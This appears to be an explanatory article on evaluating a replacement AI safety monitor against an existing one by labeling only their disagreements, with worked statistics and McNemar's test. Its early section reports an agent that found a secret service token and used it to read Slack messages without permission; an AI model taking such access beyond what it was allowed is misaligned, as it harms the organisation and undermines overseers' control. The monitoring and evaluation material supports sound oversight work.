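# Comparing two AI safety monitors by labeling only the cases where they disagree

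## Two monitors, their errors and a limited number of human labels

An AI safety monitor reads a record of what an AI model did and either flags the record as unsafe or clears it. The monitor is usually a language model too. The monitors that AI companies described in 2026 mostly watch agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a company's chat system. The record of one task, called a transcript, contains the user's instructions, the agent's actions and their results, and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts.

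A developer that has built a new monitor needs to know whether it is better than the one already running. An inexpensive way to find out is to run both on the same transcripts and have people read and label only those on which the monitors disagree. It is less clear how much these labels can establish, because nobody reads the far larger number of transcripts on which the monitors agree.

### What monitors do and who reads their flags

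*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, describes how AI companies usually monitor the agents they use internally. A monitor checks the agents' transcripts and flags suspicious activity. Human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is concerning and decide how to respond. GovAI calls this monitoring "offline" because it happens after the agent has acted.

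OpenAI has published more detail than most. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September, describes a system that monitors all of the model's internal tool-using work and pages staff, who can stop a workload. For outside customers, the monitor reads the agent's chain of thought, its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs, and checks for signs that the agent is going beyond its instructions. If it detects something potentially severe, it can pause or end the conversation without waiting for a person. In one flagged case, from a simulation of internal coding work, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the settings of a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without explicit permission in the conversation.

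OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that by late October had four automated layers ahead of the human response: activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. Shah and Flynn's *Securing the future of AI agents* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind prototype that reviews coding agents' work after the fact and escalates findings for human review. Their team had analyzed a million coding tasks by June. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misread a request or were overeager to complete it, without adversarial intent. A reviewer who labels cases safe or unsafe therefore needs a rule that does not depend on the agent meaning harm.

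These systems change often. OpenAI says that it is still refining its monitoring as it learns from model behavior, and a replacement monitor may use a different underlying model, new instructions or a different threshold for raising a flag. Cost is another reason to replace a monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring all of Astra's tool use by outside customers comes at "significant compute cost", so a monitor that catches just as much but uses less compute would be worth having.

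To compare the current monitor (A) fairly with a candidate replacement (B), a developer needs to run both on the same transcripts. If A ran in May and B in June, a rise in flags could come from B or from a change in what people asked the agents to do. OpenAI followed the same reasoning when it compared two agents. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, had GPT-6 Astra and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn, and ran the same monitor on the results. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, 34 of Astra's turns reached level 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's.

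Counting flags is not enough for that purpose, though. If B flags more of the same transcripts than A, the extra flags may be correct catches or false alarms, and only somebody who knows the right answers can tell which.

Developers sometimes know the correct labels because they wrote the test cases themselves. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take, and check whether their monitors flag them. OpenAI also tests its monitoring on recorded incidents, audits current internal traffic and runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers look for ways past the monitors. Results on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. GovAI has a similar complaint about OpenAI's finding that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently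 flagged. If employees notice only the obvious cases, catching all of those is weak evidence that the monitor catches the rest.

No known developer publication compares two monitors using only the cases where they disagree, though one may exist. Developers have published little on monitoring in any case. GovAI knows of only two companies that have published on their offline monitoring, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Google DeepMind prototype adds a third.

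### Two kinds of error

A case is the item a monitor gives a verdict on, here one transcript. Adjudication is a human's decision about whether a case is truly unsafe.

A false positive is a safe case that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of all safe cases that it flags. A false negative, or miss, is an unsafe case that the monitor clears, and the false-negative rate is the share of all unsafe cases that it clears. Sensitivity, which Shah and Flynn call recall, is the share of unsafe cases that the monitor flags, so it equals one minus the false-negative rate. Google DeepMind tracks it together with coverage (the fraction of traffic monitored) and time to response.

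A monitor that flags 8 of 10 unsafe cases and 50 of 10,000 safe ones has a false-negative rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The false-positive rate is low even though 50 of the monitor's 58 flags are false alarms, because it is a share of the safe cases, not of the flags. To calculate either rate, a developer has to know how many safe or unsafe cases are in the whole batch, including those that no monitor flagged.

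False positives take up reviewers' time, and they also interrupt legitimate work if the monitor can pause a conversation. They are visible because someone checks the flag and finds nothing wrong. OpenAI reported, for example, that its highest severity level, for behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan, had been triggered only by false positives and synthetic tests. Misses are harder to count because they raise no alert, so nobody has a reason to open those transcripts among the many that were not flagged. OpenAI acknowledges that its external monitor may miss misaligned behavior even with conservative thresholds.

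A monitor can avoid all misses by flagging everything, or all false alarms by flagging nothing, so a developer choosing between A and B has to compare them on both kinds of error.

### Why label the disagreements

Both rates require correct labels, and for real traffic, people have to read transcripts to produce them. That can be a lot of reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents that left about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. METR's small team handed much of the reading to AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on them, and still had doubts about whether the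 models' account was true.

An ordinary transcript may be far shorter, but even at ten minutes each, labeling 100,000 of them would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

Labeling a random sample would reduce the reading, but nearly all of it would still be harmless work because serious cases are rare. In OpenAI's simulation, the monitor rated 0.063% of Astra's turns at severity 3 or higher, so a random sample of 800 turns would contain about 0.5 such turns on average.

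Labeling disagreements looks like a much better use of the same hours. When one monitor flags a case and the other clears it, exactly one of them is wrong, and a label shows which. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so a label does not seem to change the difference between their error counts. For example, if both flag a safe transcript, each gets one more false positive, and if both clear an unsafe transcript, each gets one more miss.

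This reasoning is exact for accuracy, the share of all cases that a classifier gets right. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) shows that labels on the agreed cases cancel out of an accuracy comparison, though not out of comparisons on every performance measure. Labeling only the disagreements can save many labels. In the study's 3,200 pairs of classifiers, on tasks such as predicting diabetes and detecting malware, the two classifiers disagreed on an average of 54.5 out of 500 cases, or about 11%. Two monitors that each flag only a small fraction of their traffic will disagree on a smaller share than that, because they disagree only when exactly one of them flags a case.

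### An example with 100,000 transcripts

Suppose that a developer runs both monitors on the same 100,000 transcripts and gets the following verdicts. The numbers are invented.

| | B flags | B clears | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A flags | 400 | 300 | 700 |
| A clears | 500 | 98,800 | 99,300 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Only A flags 300 transcripts and only B flags 500, so the monitors disagree on 800. Statisticians call such cases discordant pairs. The monitors agree on the other 99,200, flagging 400 and clearing 98,800. At ten minutes per transcript, one reviewer can label the 800 disagreements in a little over three weeks.

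The table and the example assume that each monitor has one fixed threshold. Many monitors produce a score or a severity level, and the developer decides how high it must be to flag a case. That choice can greatly change the number of flagged cases. On OpenAI's scale, a threshold at severity 3 would flag 0.063% of Astra's simulated turns, while a threshold at severity 1 would flag about 13.7%, over 200 times as many.

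Both monitors also run on every transcript. If the developer had saved money by running B only on the 700 transcripts that A flagged, it would never have found the 500 that only B flags. Real coverage can be less complete. For example, OpenAI's external monitor cannot join some kinds of request into a complete record of the agent's work. In layered systems, later filters can also discard a transcript that an earlier stage flagged, as GovAI points out, so for these systems the table records the final verdict.

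Finally, the example assumes that the human labels are correct. Reviewers do make mistakes, and enough mistakes could change the result.

The reviewers now read the 800 transcripts on which A and B disagree. Of the 300 that only A flagged, 30 are unsafe cases that B missed and 270 are false positives for A. Of the 500 that only B flagged, 60 are unsafe cases that A missed and 440 are false positives for B.

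| Group | Transcripts | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both flag | 400 | t | 400 − t |
| Only A flags | 300 | 30 | 270 |
| Only B flags | 500 | 60 | 440 |
| Neither flags | 98,800 | s | 98,800 − s |

Nobody has labeled the cases where the monitors agree, so we don't know t, the number of unsafe transcripts among the 400 that both monitors flagged, or s, the number among the 98,800 that both cleared. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues use the same letters. Given only the 800 labels, t could be anything from 0 to 400 and s anything from 0 to 98,800. Learning t is easier than learning s. Human reviewers check flagged transcripts in the normal course of monitoring, so a developer may learn t, or most of it, with little extra work, but they aren't normally sent the transcripts that both monitors cleared.

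## What follows by arithmetic from labels on the disagreements

Once reviewers have labeled the 800 disagreements, a developer can calculate some comparisons between A and B exactly. Other comparisons depend on two unknowns, the number of unsafe transcripts that both monitors flagged (t) and the number that both cleared (s). Statisticians call a quantity identified if the available data determine its value.

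The arithmetic applies only to this batch of 100,000 transcripts. Judging whether B would do as well on next month's traffic takes a statistical test, because B's results depend partly on chance.

### Why agreed cases cancel

A misses the 60 unsafe transcripts that only B flagged and the s unsafe transcripts that both monitors cleared, which makes 60 + s misses. B misses the 30 that only A flagged and the same s transcripts, which makes 30 + s. Both totals are unknown because s is unknown, but A misses 30 more than B whatever s is.

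The same arithmetic applies to false positives. Both monitors flagged the same 400 − t safe transcripts. A had another 270 false positives that B did not share, and B had 440 of its own.

| | A | B | B minus A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe cases caught | 30 + t | 60 + t | +30 |
| Misses | 60 + s | 30 + s | −30 |
| False positives | 670 − t | 840 − t | +170 |
| All errors | 730 − t + s | 870 − t + s | +140 |

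B therefore catches 30 more unsafe transcripts and raises 170 more false alarms. A makes 140 fewer errors, so its accuracy is 0.14 percentage points higher. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues give a general formula. If A alone flags *a* cases, of which *u* are unsafe, and B alone flags *b* cases, of which *v* are unsafe, then A gets 2(*u* − *v*) + *b* − *a* more cases right than B. Here that is 2(30 − 60) + 500 − 300 = 140.

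The same cancellation works with more than two candidates. In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) ran 108 comparisons among sets of four or eight classifiers on nine datasets, revealing the label of every case on which at least two candidates disagreed. Those labels identified the most accurate classifier in all 108 comparisons, as the subtraction guarantees. On average, about 21% of the cases needed labels.

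A is more accurate, but it may not be the better safety monitor, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. This favors a monitor that rarely flags anything. A monitor that flagged nothing would make 90 + t + s errors, which is fewer than A makes if t is below 320.

A developer can also apply the cancellation separately to coding tasks, or to any other part of the traffic. But as *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) points out, it stops working if the developer compares each monitor's error rate on its own worst type of task. Suppose half of the 100,000 transcripts are coding tasks and half office work, with 400 disagreements in each. On the disagreements, A makes 230 errors in coding and 100 in office work, while B makes 170 and 300. A looks safer by this standard, because its worst total is 230 and B's is 300. But if both monitors also make the same 200 errors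 on coding transcripts where they agree, and none on office transcripts where they agree, B is safer, because its worst total is 370 and A's is 430.

### Putting a cost on each error

A developer that cares more about misses than about false alarms can weight each error by the harm it does. If every miss does harm m and every false alarm does harm f, replacing A with B avoids 30m of harm and adds 170f. Both t and s cancel again. The replacement reduces total harm if m/f is greater than 170/30, which means that one miss does more harm than about 5.7 false alarms.

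If reviewers spend ten minutes on each false alarm, B's 170 extra false alarms take about 28 hours, or 57 minutes for each extra unsafe transcript B catches. If false alarms do no other harm, that seems worthwhile when the unsafe transcripts show agents using credentials without permission. The extra false alarms are harder to justify if every flag also pauses a customer's work.

People will disagree about how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, from the medical literature, treats this kind of number as subjective and suggests plotting the result for a range of reasonable values. A range is often enough to make the decision. If one engineer thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms and another thinks it is as bad as 1,000, both should choose B. They need to settle their disagreement only if their estimates fall on opposite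 sides of 5.7.

The break-even ratio may not apply to other traffic. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) describes the trade-off between two medical tests in the same way, as extra false positives per extra true positive, and warns that the ratio depends on how common the condition is. If unsafe transcripts became half as common and neither monitor's error rates changed, B would catch about 15 more of them than A but still raise about 170 more false alarms, so the break-even ratio would double to about 11.

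Misses also vary in seriousness. The cases where the monitors agree still cancel when some mistakes do more harm than others, as long as a given mistake does the same harm whichever monitor makes it. Reviewers can therefore record severity for just the disagreements, as they read them. Severity could change which monitor is chosen. For example, 5 of the 30 unsafe transcripts that only A caught might be severe, each as harmful to miss as 20 ordinary ones, and all 60 that only B caught might be ordinary. A's 30 catches would then be worth 125 ordinary ones, compared with 60 for B. A's misses would do less harm, and A would also raise fewer false alarms.

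If costs are not fixed, the comparison can depend on the agreed cases again. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less reliable as an automated guard escalates more of an agent's actions. B sends reviewers 200 more flags than A does. Suppose the extra reading made them overlook 5% of the unsafe transcripts that B flagged, when they would have overlooked none of A's. They would lose 5% of 60 + t catches, which would reduce B's advantage from 30 to 27 if t is 0 and to 7 if t is 400. The break-even ratio would be about 6 in the first case and 24 in the second.

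Some developers would rather limit false alarms than put a number on the harm each one does. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a language model's internal activations, describes both options. A developer can specify the harms and benefits of the monitor's decisions, or look for the threshold that catches the most unsafe cases while keeping the false-positive rate within a set limit.

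Labels on the disagreements may not show whether a monitor is within such a budget. If the limit is 0.5%, or about 500 false positives in this batch, A meets it only if t is at least about 170, and B only if t is at least about 340. Depending on t, the developer might have to reject both monitors, accept only A, or choose B because both qualify and B catches more.

A limit on total flags is easier to check because the developer can count A's 700 flags and B's 900 before anyone labels a transcript. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), the two kinds of limit coincide in deployment, where misuse is rare and most flagged traffic is harmless. That holds in the example if t is small, but if t is 400, only 270 of A's 700 flags are false alarms.

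### Differences in error rates

The whole batch contains 90 + t + s unsafe transcripts, so B's sensitivity is (60 + t)/(90 + t + s) and A's is (30 + t)/(90 + t + s). The difference is 30/(90 + t + s).

This is always positive, so B has the higher sensitivity. But the gain could be as large as 33 percentage points if none of the transcripts the monitors agree on are unsafe, or as small as 0.03 points if all of them are.

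Partial identification means working out every value that the missing data allow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) describes the most cautious version, which it credits to Manski's work in 1989. This version assumes nothing about why data are missing. For a share of a population, it gives a range as wide as the fraction of data missing. Here, 99.2% of the transcripts are unlabeled, so the unsafe share of the batch could be anywhere from 0.09% to 99.29%.

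About 11% of the disagreements (90 of 800) are unsafe, but that rate is a poor guide to the agreed transcripts. At least one monitor flagged each disagreement, while both left nearly all of the agreed transcripts unflagged. A developer who assumed the same rate for both groups, to replace the range with a single number, would estimate roughly 11,000 unsafe transcripts among the agreed ones.

Less extreme values of s still leave a lot of uncertainty. The table below is for t = 200, the case where half of the transcripts that both monitors flagged are unsafe. All three rows are consistent with the same 800 labels.

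| Shared misses (s) | A's sensitivity | B's sensitivity | Gain in sensitivity, in points | Rise in false-positive rate, in points |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 76.7% | 86.7% | 10.0 | 0.17 |
| 210 | 46.0% | 52.0% | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| 1,710 | 11.5% | 13.0% | 1.5 | 0.17 |

In the last row, B catches only about one in eight unsafe transcripts, and its advantage over A is small. Yet the shared misses that cause this make up less than 2% of the transcripts that both monitors cleared.

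The rise in the false-positive rate barely changes because its denominator, the number of safe transcripts, is close to 100,000 in every row. The rise is exactly 170/(99,910 − t − s). If at most 5% of the traffic is unsafe, this is between 0.17 and 0.18 points, and even at 15% it would be only 0.20. With no limit on the number of unsafe transcripts, it could reach 24 points, so the developer does need to assume a limit, but a very loose one is enough.

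A developer needs only the total number of unsafe transcripts, not t and s separately, to calculate both differences exactly. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, used this fact at Medtronic, a medical device company, to evaluate an update to a model that checks heart recordings for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. The old and new models disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labeled only those. The researchers based the total number of true cases on an earlier finding that 61.5% of such recordings showed fibrillation.

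To get the new model's absolute error rates, they also had to assume that the old model still correctly cleared 72.7% of recordings without fibrillation, as it had in earlier testing. On that assumption, the new model correctly cleared 87.5%, a gain of 14.8 points.

As a check, experts labeled all 1,372 recordings in a second dataset. The new model correctly cleared 88.9% of those without fibrillation, very close to the estimate. But the old model cleared 81.4%, so the gain was 7.5 points, about half the estimated gain. The second dataset came from different patients, which may explain some of the discrepancy. Still, the estimate for the new model depends heavily on the rate assumed for the old one. If the researchers had started from 81.4%, the same 307 labels would have given the new model 96.2%.

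The total number of unsafe cases also determines which monitor has the higher balanced accuracy, which is the average of a monitor's sensitivity and the share of safe cases it clears. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues show that once this total is known, labels on the disagreements are enough to calculate the difference in balanced accuracy. In the example, B has the higher balanced accuracy if fewer than 15,000 of the 100,000 transcripts are unsafe, and A does if more are. B is therefore very likely to have higher balanced accuracy but lower ordinary accuracy, unless "unsafe" is defined very broadly, for example as severity 1 or higher on OpenAI's scale, which covered nearly 15% of turns in the Astra simulation.

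Without the total number of unsafe transcripts, we can tell little from the disagreements about how good either monitor is. A's sensitivity could be from 0.03% to 87.8%, and B's from 0.06% to 93.9%. A therefore misses at least 12.2% of unsafe transcripts and B at least 6.1%, but the labels put no useful upper limit on the share either monitor misses. Developers face this problem with a single monitor too. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted evaluations and red-teaming.

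The labels show that B's sensitivity is higher than A's, but subtracting one of these ranges from the other would wrongly suggest that it might be 88 points lower. That figure combines B's lowest value with A's highest, which can't both be true because they require different numbers of unsafe transcripts in the same batch. Kuboyama likewise notes that, for classifiers in general, an unread label must take the same value in both candidates' scores, and that a comparison that ignores this gives too wide a range.

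### Ratios of error rates

Both monitors' rates have the same denominator, so dividing one by the other removes the unknown total. B's sensitivity divided by A's is (60 + t)/(30 + t), which lies between 1.07 and 2. B's false-positive rate divided by A's is (840 − t)/(670 − t), which lies between 1.25 and 1.63. Neither ratio depends on s, so also labeling the 400 transcripts that both monitors flagged would give both ratios exactly. If t is 200, B's sensitivity is 1.13 times A's and its false-positive rate is 1.36 times A's.

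Ratios can make the same result look very different. If t is 0, B doubles the sensitivity and raises the false-positive rate by 25%, which looks excellent. If t is 400, B raises the sensitivity by 7% and the false-positive rate by 63%, which looks bad. In both cases B catches 30 more unsafe transcripts and raises 170 more false alarms, so the break-even cost ratio is 5.7.

The ratio of misses needs the most care because it depends on s, the number of shared misses, which is the hardest number to learn. On the disagreements, A misses 60 unsafe transcripts and B misses 30, so the ratio of B's total misses to A's is (30 + s)/(60 + s). B halves the number of misses only if s is 0, and the ratio approaches 1 as s increases. If s is 240, or about one in every 410 agreed-clear transcripts, A has 300 misses and B has 270, which is only 10% fewer.

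The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) includes an example that shows how large this effect can be. A new test and an old test disagree on 9 of 220 patients. Six of those 9 have the disease, and the new test detects 5 of them while the old test detects 1. Among the disagreements, the old test therefore misses five times as many sick patients as the new one. But both tests also miss another 6 sick patients, so the totals are 11 for the old test and 7 for the new one, a ratio of about 1.6.

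The new test is right on 8 of the 9 disagreements and the old test on 1, so the new test gets exactly 7 more of the 220 patients right. The FDA concludes that resolving the disagreements can show which test is right more often but cannot quantify "how much more." That is correct for error rates and their ratios, but not for the difference in the number of patients each test gets right.

### When one monitor is better on both errors

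In the FDA's example, the new test detects 4 more sick patients than the old one and gives 3 fewer false alarms. It makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is the better choice on accuracy grounds however misses are weighed against false alarms. Labels on the disagreements are enough to show this, because they determine the signs of both differences in counts, and the differences in rates have the same signs.

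B misses fewer unsafe transcripts than A but raises more false alarms, so it has no such advantage. This is partly because B flags more transcripts. Every flag is either a catch or a false alarm, so B's 200 additional flags are the sum of 30 additional catches and 170 additional false alarms. To make fewer errors of both kinds while flagging 200 more transcripts, B would have to catch over 200 more unsafe ones.

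Lowering a monitor's threshold always produces this pattern. With a lower threshold, A would flag everything it flags now and some further transcripts, so it could not miss more than before or raise fewer false alarms. The same is true if A flags 200 more transcripts at random. It would probably catch almost nothing extra, but any unsafe transcript among them would count as a reduction in misses. Fewer misses alone are therefore weak evidence that a replacement monitor is better at telling safe transcripts from unsafe ones.

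B's 30 extra catches are far more than 200 random flags would likely produce. It is harder to tell whether A would also catch at least 30 more if the developer lowered A's threshold until it too flagged 900 transcripts. If so, the developer could get B's benefit by changing one setting on the monitor it already has.

A developer can avoid much of this problem by setting the thresholds so that both monitors flag the same number of transcripts. Then, if one monitor catches 10 more unsafe transcripts than the other, it must also raise 10 fewer false alarms, so it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

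It is best to match the thresholds before labeling starts. If the developer raised B's threshold afterward to bring its 900 flags down to 700, B might stop flagging some of the 400 transcripts that both monitors had flagged. Those transcripts would become new, unlabeled disagreements.

### Which claims the labels support

The table sorts the claims a developer might make about A and B after labeling only the 800 disagreements. A claim is settled if the labels fix the answer and bounded if they limit it to a range. It is undetermined if the missing labels, for cases where A and B agree, could reverse the answer or give it almost any value. Two of the claims use precision, the share of cases flagged by a monitor that are unsafe, and F1, a score that combines precision with sensitivity.

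| Claim | What the labels show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| B catches more unsafe cases | 30 more | Settled |
| B raises more false alarms | 170 more | Settled |
| A is more accurate | By 140 cases, or 0.14 points | Settled |
| B costs less, with a fixed cost for each kind of error | True if a miss costs more than about 5.7 false alarms | Settled once the developer chooses the costs |
| B has higher sensitivity and a higher false-positive rate | True for every t and s | Settled |
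| Size of B's gain in sensitivity | 0.03 to 33 points | Bounded, but very loosely |
| B's sensitivity divided by A's | 1.07 to 2 | Bounded |
| B's misses divided by A's | 0.5 to almost 1 | Bounded |
| B's false-positive rate divided by A's | 1.25 to 1.63 | Bounded |
| Rise in the false-positive rate | 0.17 to 0.18 points if at most 5% of traffic is unsafe | Bounded, given that assumption |
| Either monitor catches most unsafe cases | A misses at least 12.2% and B at least 6.1%, with no useful ceiling | Undetermined |
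| Either monitor keeps its false-positive rate below 0.5% | Depends mostly on t | Undetermined |
| B has better balanced accuracy | True if fewer than 15,000 transcripts are unsafe | Undetermined without a limit on that number |
| B has better precision or F1 | Agreed cases can reverse the order | Undetermined |
| A has the lower error rate on its worst type of task | Depends on shared errors within each type | Undetermined |

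## Statistical tests on the disagreements

B's 30 extra catches and 170 extra false alarms are exact counts for this batch, but B may have been lucky. A statistical test measures how easily luck could produce a lead this large. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that testing the gap between two AI models makes sense only if the questions they answered are a sample from a larger population. For monitors, that population is the traffic B would read after replacing A.

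The test result applies only to traffic like the batch. If customers start giving agents a different kind of work next month, a test on this month's transcripts won't show how the monitors compare on that work.

### McNemar's test

*Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (McNemar, 1947) introduced the standard test for this situation. The null hypothesis is that A and B are equally sensitive, meaning that each flags the same share of unsafe transcripts. Transcripts that both flag count equally toward each monitor's share, so the share that only A flags must equal the share that only B flags. An unsafe transcript on which the monitors disagree is then equally likely to have been flagged by A or by B.

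The reviewers found 90 unsafe disagreements, so two equally sensitive monitors would each catch about 45. The actual split was 60 to 30 in B's favor. Ninety tosses of a fair coin give a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 0.2% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and it is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a result significant.

As in the arithmetic, the unknown t and s cancel. The test also does not assume that the monitors make mistakes independently. Two very similar monitors will disagree less often, but if they are equally sensitive, each is still equally likely to be right about an unsafe case on which they disagree.

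### Choosing a version of the test

Statisticians use several versions, which differ in how they turn the split into a p-value:

- The exact version adds up the binomial (coin-toss) probabilities of every split at least as uneven as the observed one.
- The chi-square version squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. Here that is 30²/90 = 10, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.
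- The continuity-corrected version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which brings the result close to the exact one.
- The mid-p version takes the exact p-value and subtracts the probability of the observed split itself.

For the 60–30 split it makes no practical difference which version the developer uses. For small counts it can decide the result.

| Unsafe disagreements (B–A) | Exact | Mid-p | Chi-square | Continuity-corrected |
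|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60–30 | 0.0021 | 0.0015 | 0.0016 | 0.0022 |
| 6–3 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| 6–0 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| 5–0 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.025 | 0.074 |

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version of the test wrongly finds a difference between two equal proportions. They covered 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs, using a 5% significance level. The exact version's error rate averaged only 2.0%, and a test this strict also overlooks real differences. The chi-square version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but was never higher than 5.37%. The mid-p version's rate never exceeded 5%, and it was almost as good as chi-square at finding real differences. They recommend mid-p, or chi-square for anyone who can accept rates slightly above 5%, and advise against ever using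 the exact version or the chi-square version with continuity correction.

Many researchers still follow the older advice. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) and *Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) both use the exact version for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and the continuity-corrected version for 25 or more. Fagerland and colleagues reject both versions. The review *TRIAGE* is closer to their view and notes that analysts often prefer mid-p in small to moderate samples. The choice may matter less in bigger studies. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items, the exact version found a real difference 76% of the time and mid-p found it 79% of the time.

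Mid-p is a sensible default for comparing monitors, but its error rate can exceed 5% when unsafe disagreements are very few. If there are exactly five, two equally sensitive monitors will split them 5–0 one way or the other in 1 of 16 cases (6.25%), and every such split is significant under mid-p. Mid-p's good record is an average over studies with different numbers of disagreements. A developer that has promised never to exceed a 5% error rate should therefore use the exact version, which can't reach significance with fewer than six unsafe disagreements.

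The developer should choose between the chi-square and exact versions of the test before seeing the labels. Kotawala compared two language models on a benchmark of 10,042 questions and found p = 0.049 with the chi-square version and p = 0.054 with the exact version. Someone who chose the version afterward could report the difference as significant at the 0.05 level or not.

### Running the test on misses, false alarms and overall correctness

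The developer can run the same test on the 710 safe disagreements to compare false alarms, and on all 800 to compare overall correctness.

| Comparison | Split | Chi-square | p-value | Favors |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Unsafe transcripts that only one monitor caught | B 60, A 30 | 10.0 | 0.0016 | B |
| False alarms that only one monitor raised | B 440, A 270 | 40.7 | about 2 in 10 billion | A |
| Disagreements that each monitor got right | A 470, B 330 | 24.5 | under 1 in a million | A |

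All three results are significant, and they are consistent with each other. A is right more often overall because it does better on the safe disagreements, which outnumber the unsafe ones by about eight to one. A developer that ran only the test of overall correctness would get a very small p-value in favor of A, even though A misses more unsafe cases.

Running three tests also raises the chance that at least one result is significant by luck. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. This raises the p-value for misses to about 0.005, so the conclusion still holds.

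It is easy to run the wrong test, because statistics software usually takes a two-by-two table and the table of the monitors' verdicts, with its 300 and 500 disagreements, is one. Testing that table gives a chi-square of 50 and a p-value of about 1.5 in a trillion, but the test compares only how often A and B raise a flag. The developer could have calculated the result before anyone read a transcript, and it would be the same if A had caught the 60 unsafe transcripts and B the 30. Testing sensitivity requires a table of unsafe transcripts only, and testing false-positive rates a table of safe ones.

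The developer also has to keep each monitor's verdict on each transcript. A flagged 700 transcripts and B flagged 900, but those totals are compatible with anything from 200 to 1,600 disagreements. The University of Virginia Library's *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Binary Diagnostic Tests* illustrates the problem, apparently unintentionally. It starts from the totals for two methods of predicting lung infections in 11,960 people with cystic fibrosis. To create pairs, its code assigns both methods' positive results to the first patients on the list. As a result, the same method gives the positive result in all 1,219 disagreements among the uninfected patients. The difference of 17.7 percentage points between the two specificities (the shares of uninfected patients that each method clears) is correct, but the test statistic and the interval depend on the artificial pairs.

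A nonsignificant result can also occur when large differences cancel out. *Instability Floors* (2026), on auditing clinical AI agents for bias, warns that a signed test such as McNemar's can miss opposite effects in different cases. Suppose A caught 40 unsafe coding transcripts that B missed, and B caught 5 that A missed. If the counts for office work were reversed, the overall split would be 45–45, with a p-value of 1. Each monitor would still have a serious weakness, and the developer might do best to use A for coding and B for office work.

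### How many unsafe disagreements a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. For McNemar's test on misses, power depends mainly on the number of unsafe transcripts on which the monitors disagree. Even in a batch of a million transcripts, the test has little power if there are only five such disagreements.

Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. The formula that Kotawala uses for the required number of cases is

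N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap².

Here, the gap is B's lead in catches per transcript, 30/100,000. The variance of the difference between the monitors' catches on one transcript is very close to the share of transcripts that are unsafe disagreements, 90/100,000. The formula gives a required sample size of about 78,500 transcripts, containing about 71 unsafe disagreements, so the batch of 100,000 was large enough, but not by much.

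Detecting a narrower lead takes many more cases. If B won 55% of unsafe disagreements instead of two-thirds, the developer would need nearly 800 of them.

If unsafe transcripts were instead a tenth as common and the monitors were unchanged, the expected split would be 6–3, which is far from significant. The developer would then need about 785,000 transcripts to reach the same 80% power, with around 5,600 disagreements to label. At ten minutes each, labeling would take one reviewer nearly six months, and almost all of the labeled transcripts would be safe.

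Safe disagreements are much more common than unsafe ones, so a developer can often show that a new monitor raises more false alarms long before it can show that the monitor catches more unsafe transcripts. If the example had only 10,000 transcripts in the same proportions, the safe disagreements would split 44–27 (p = 0.04 by chi-square) and the unsafe ones 6–3 (p = 0.32). B's lead in catches is proportionally larger than its excess of false alarms, but the lead is based on only nine disagreements, so the high p-value is not evidence that B has no benefit.

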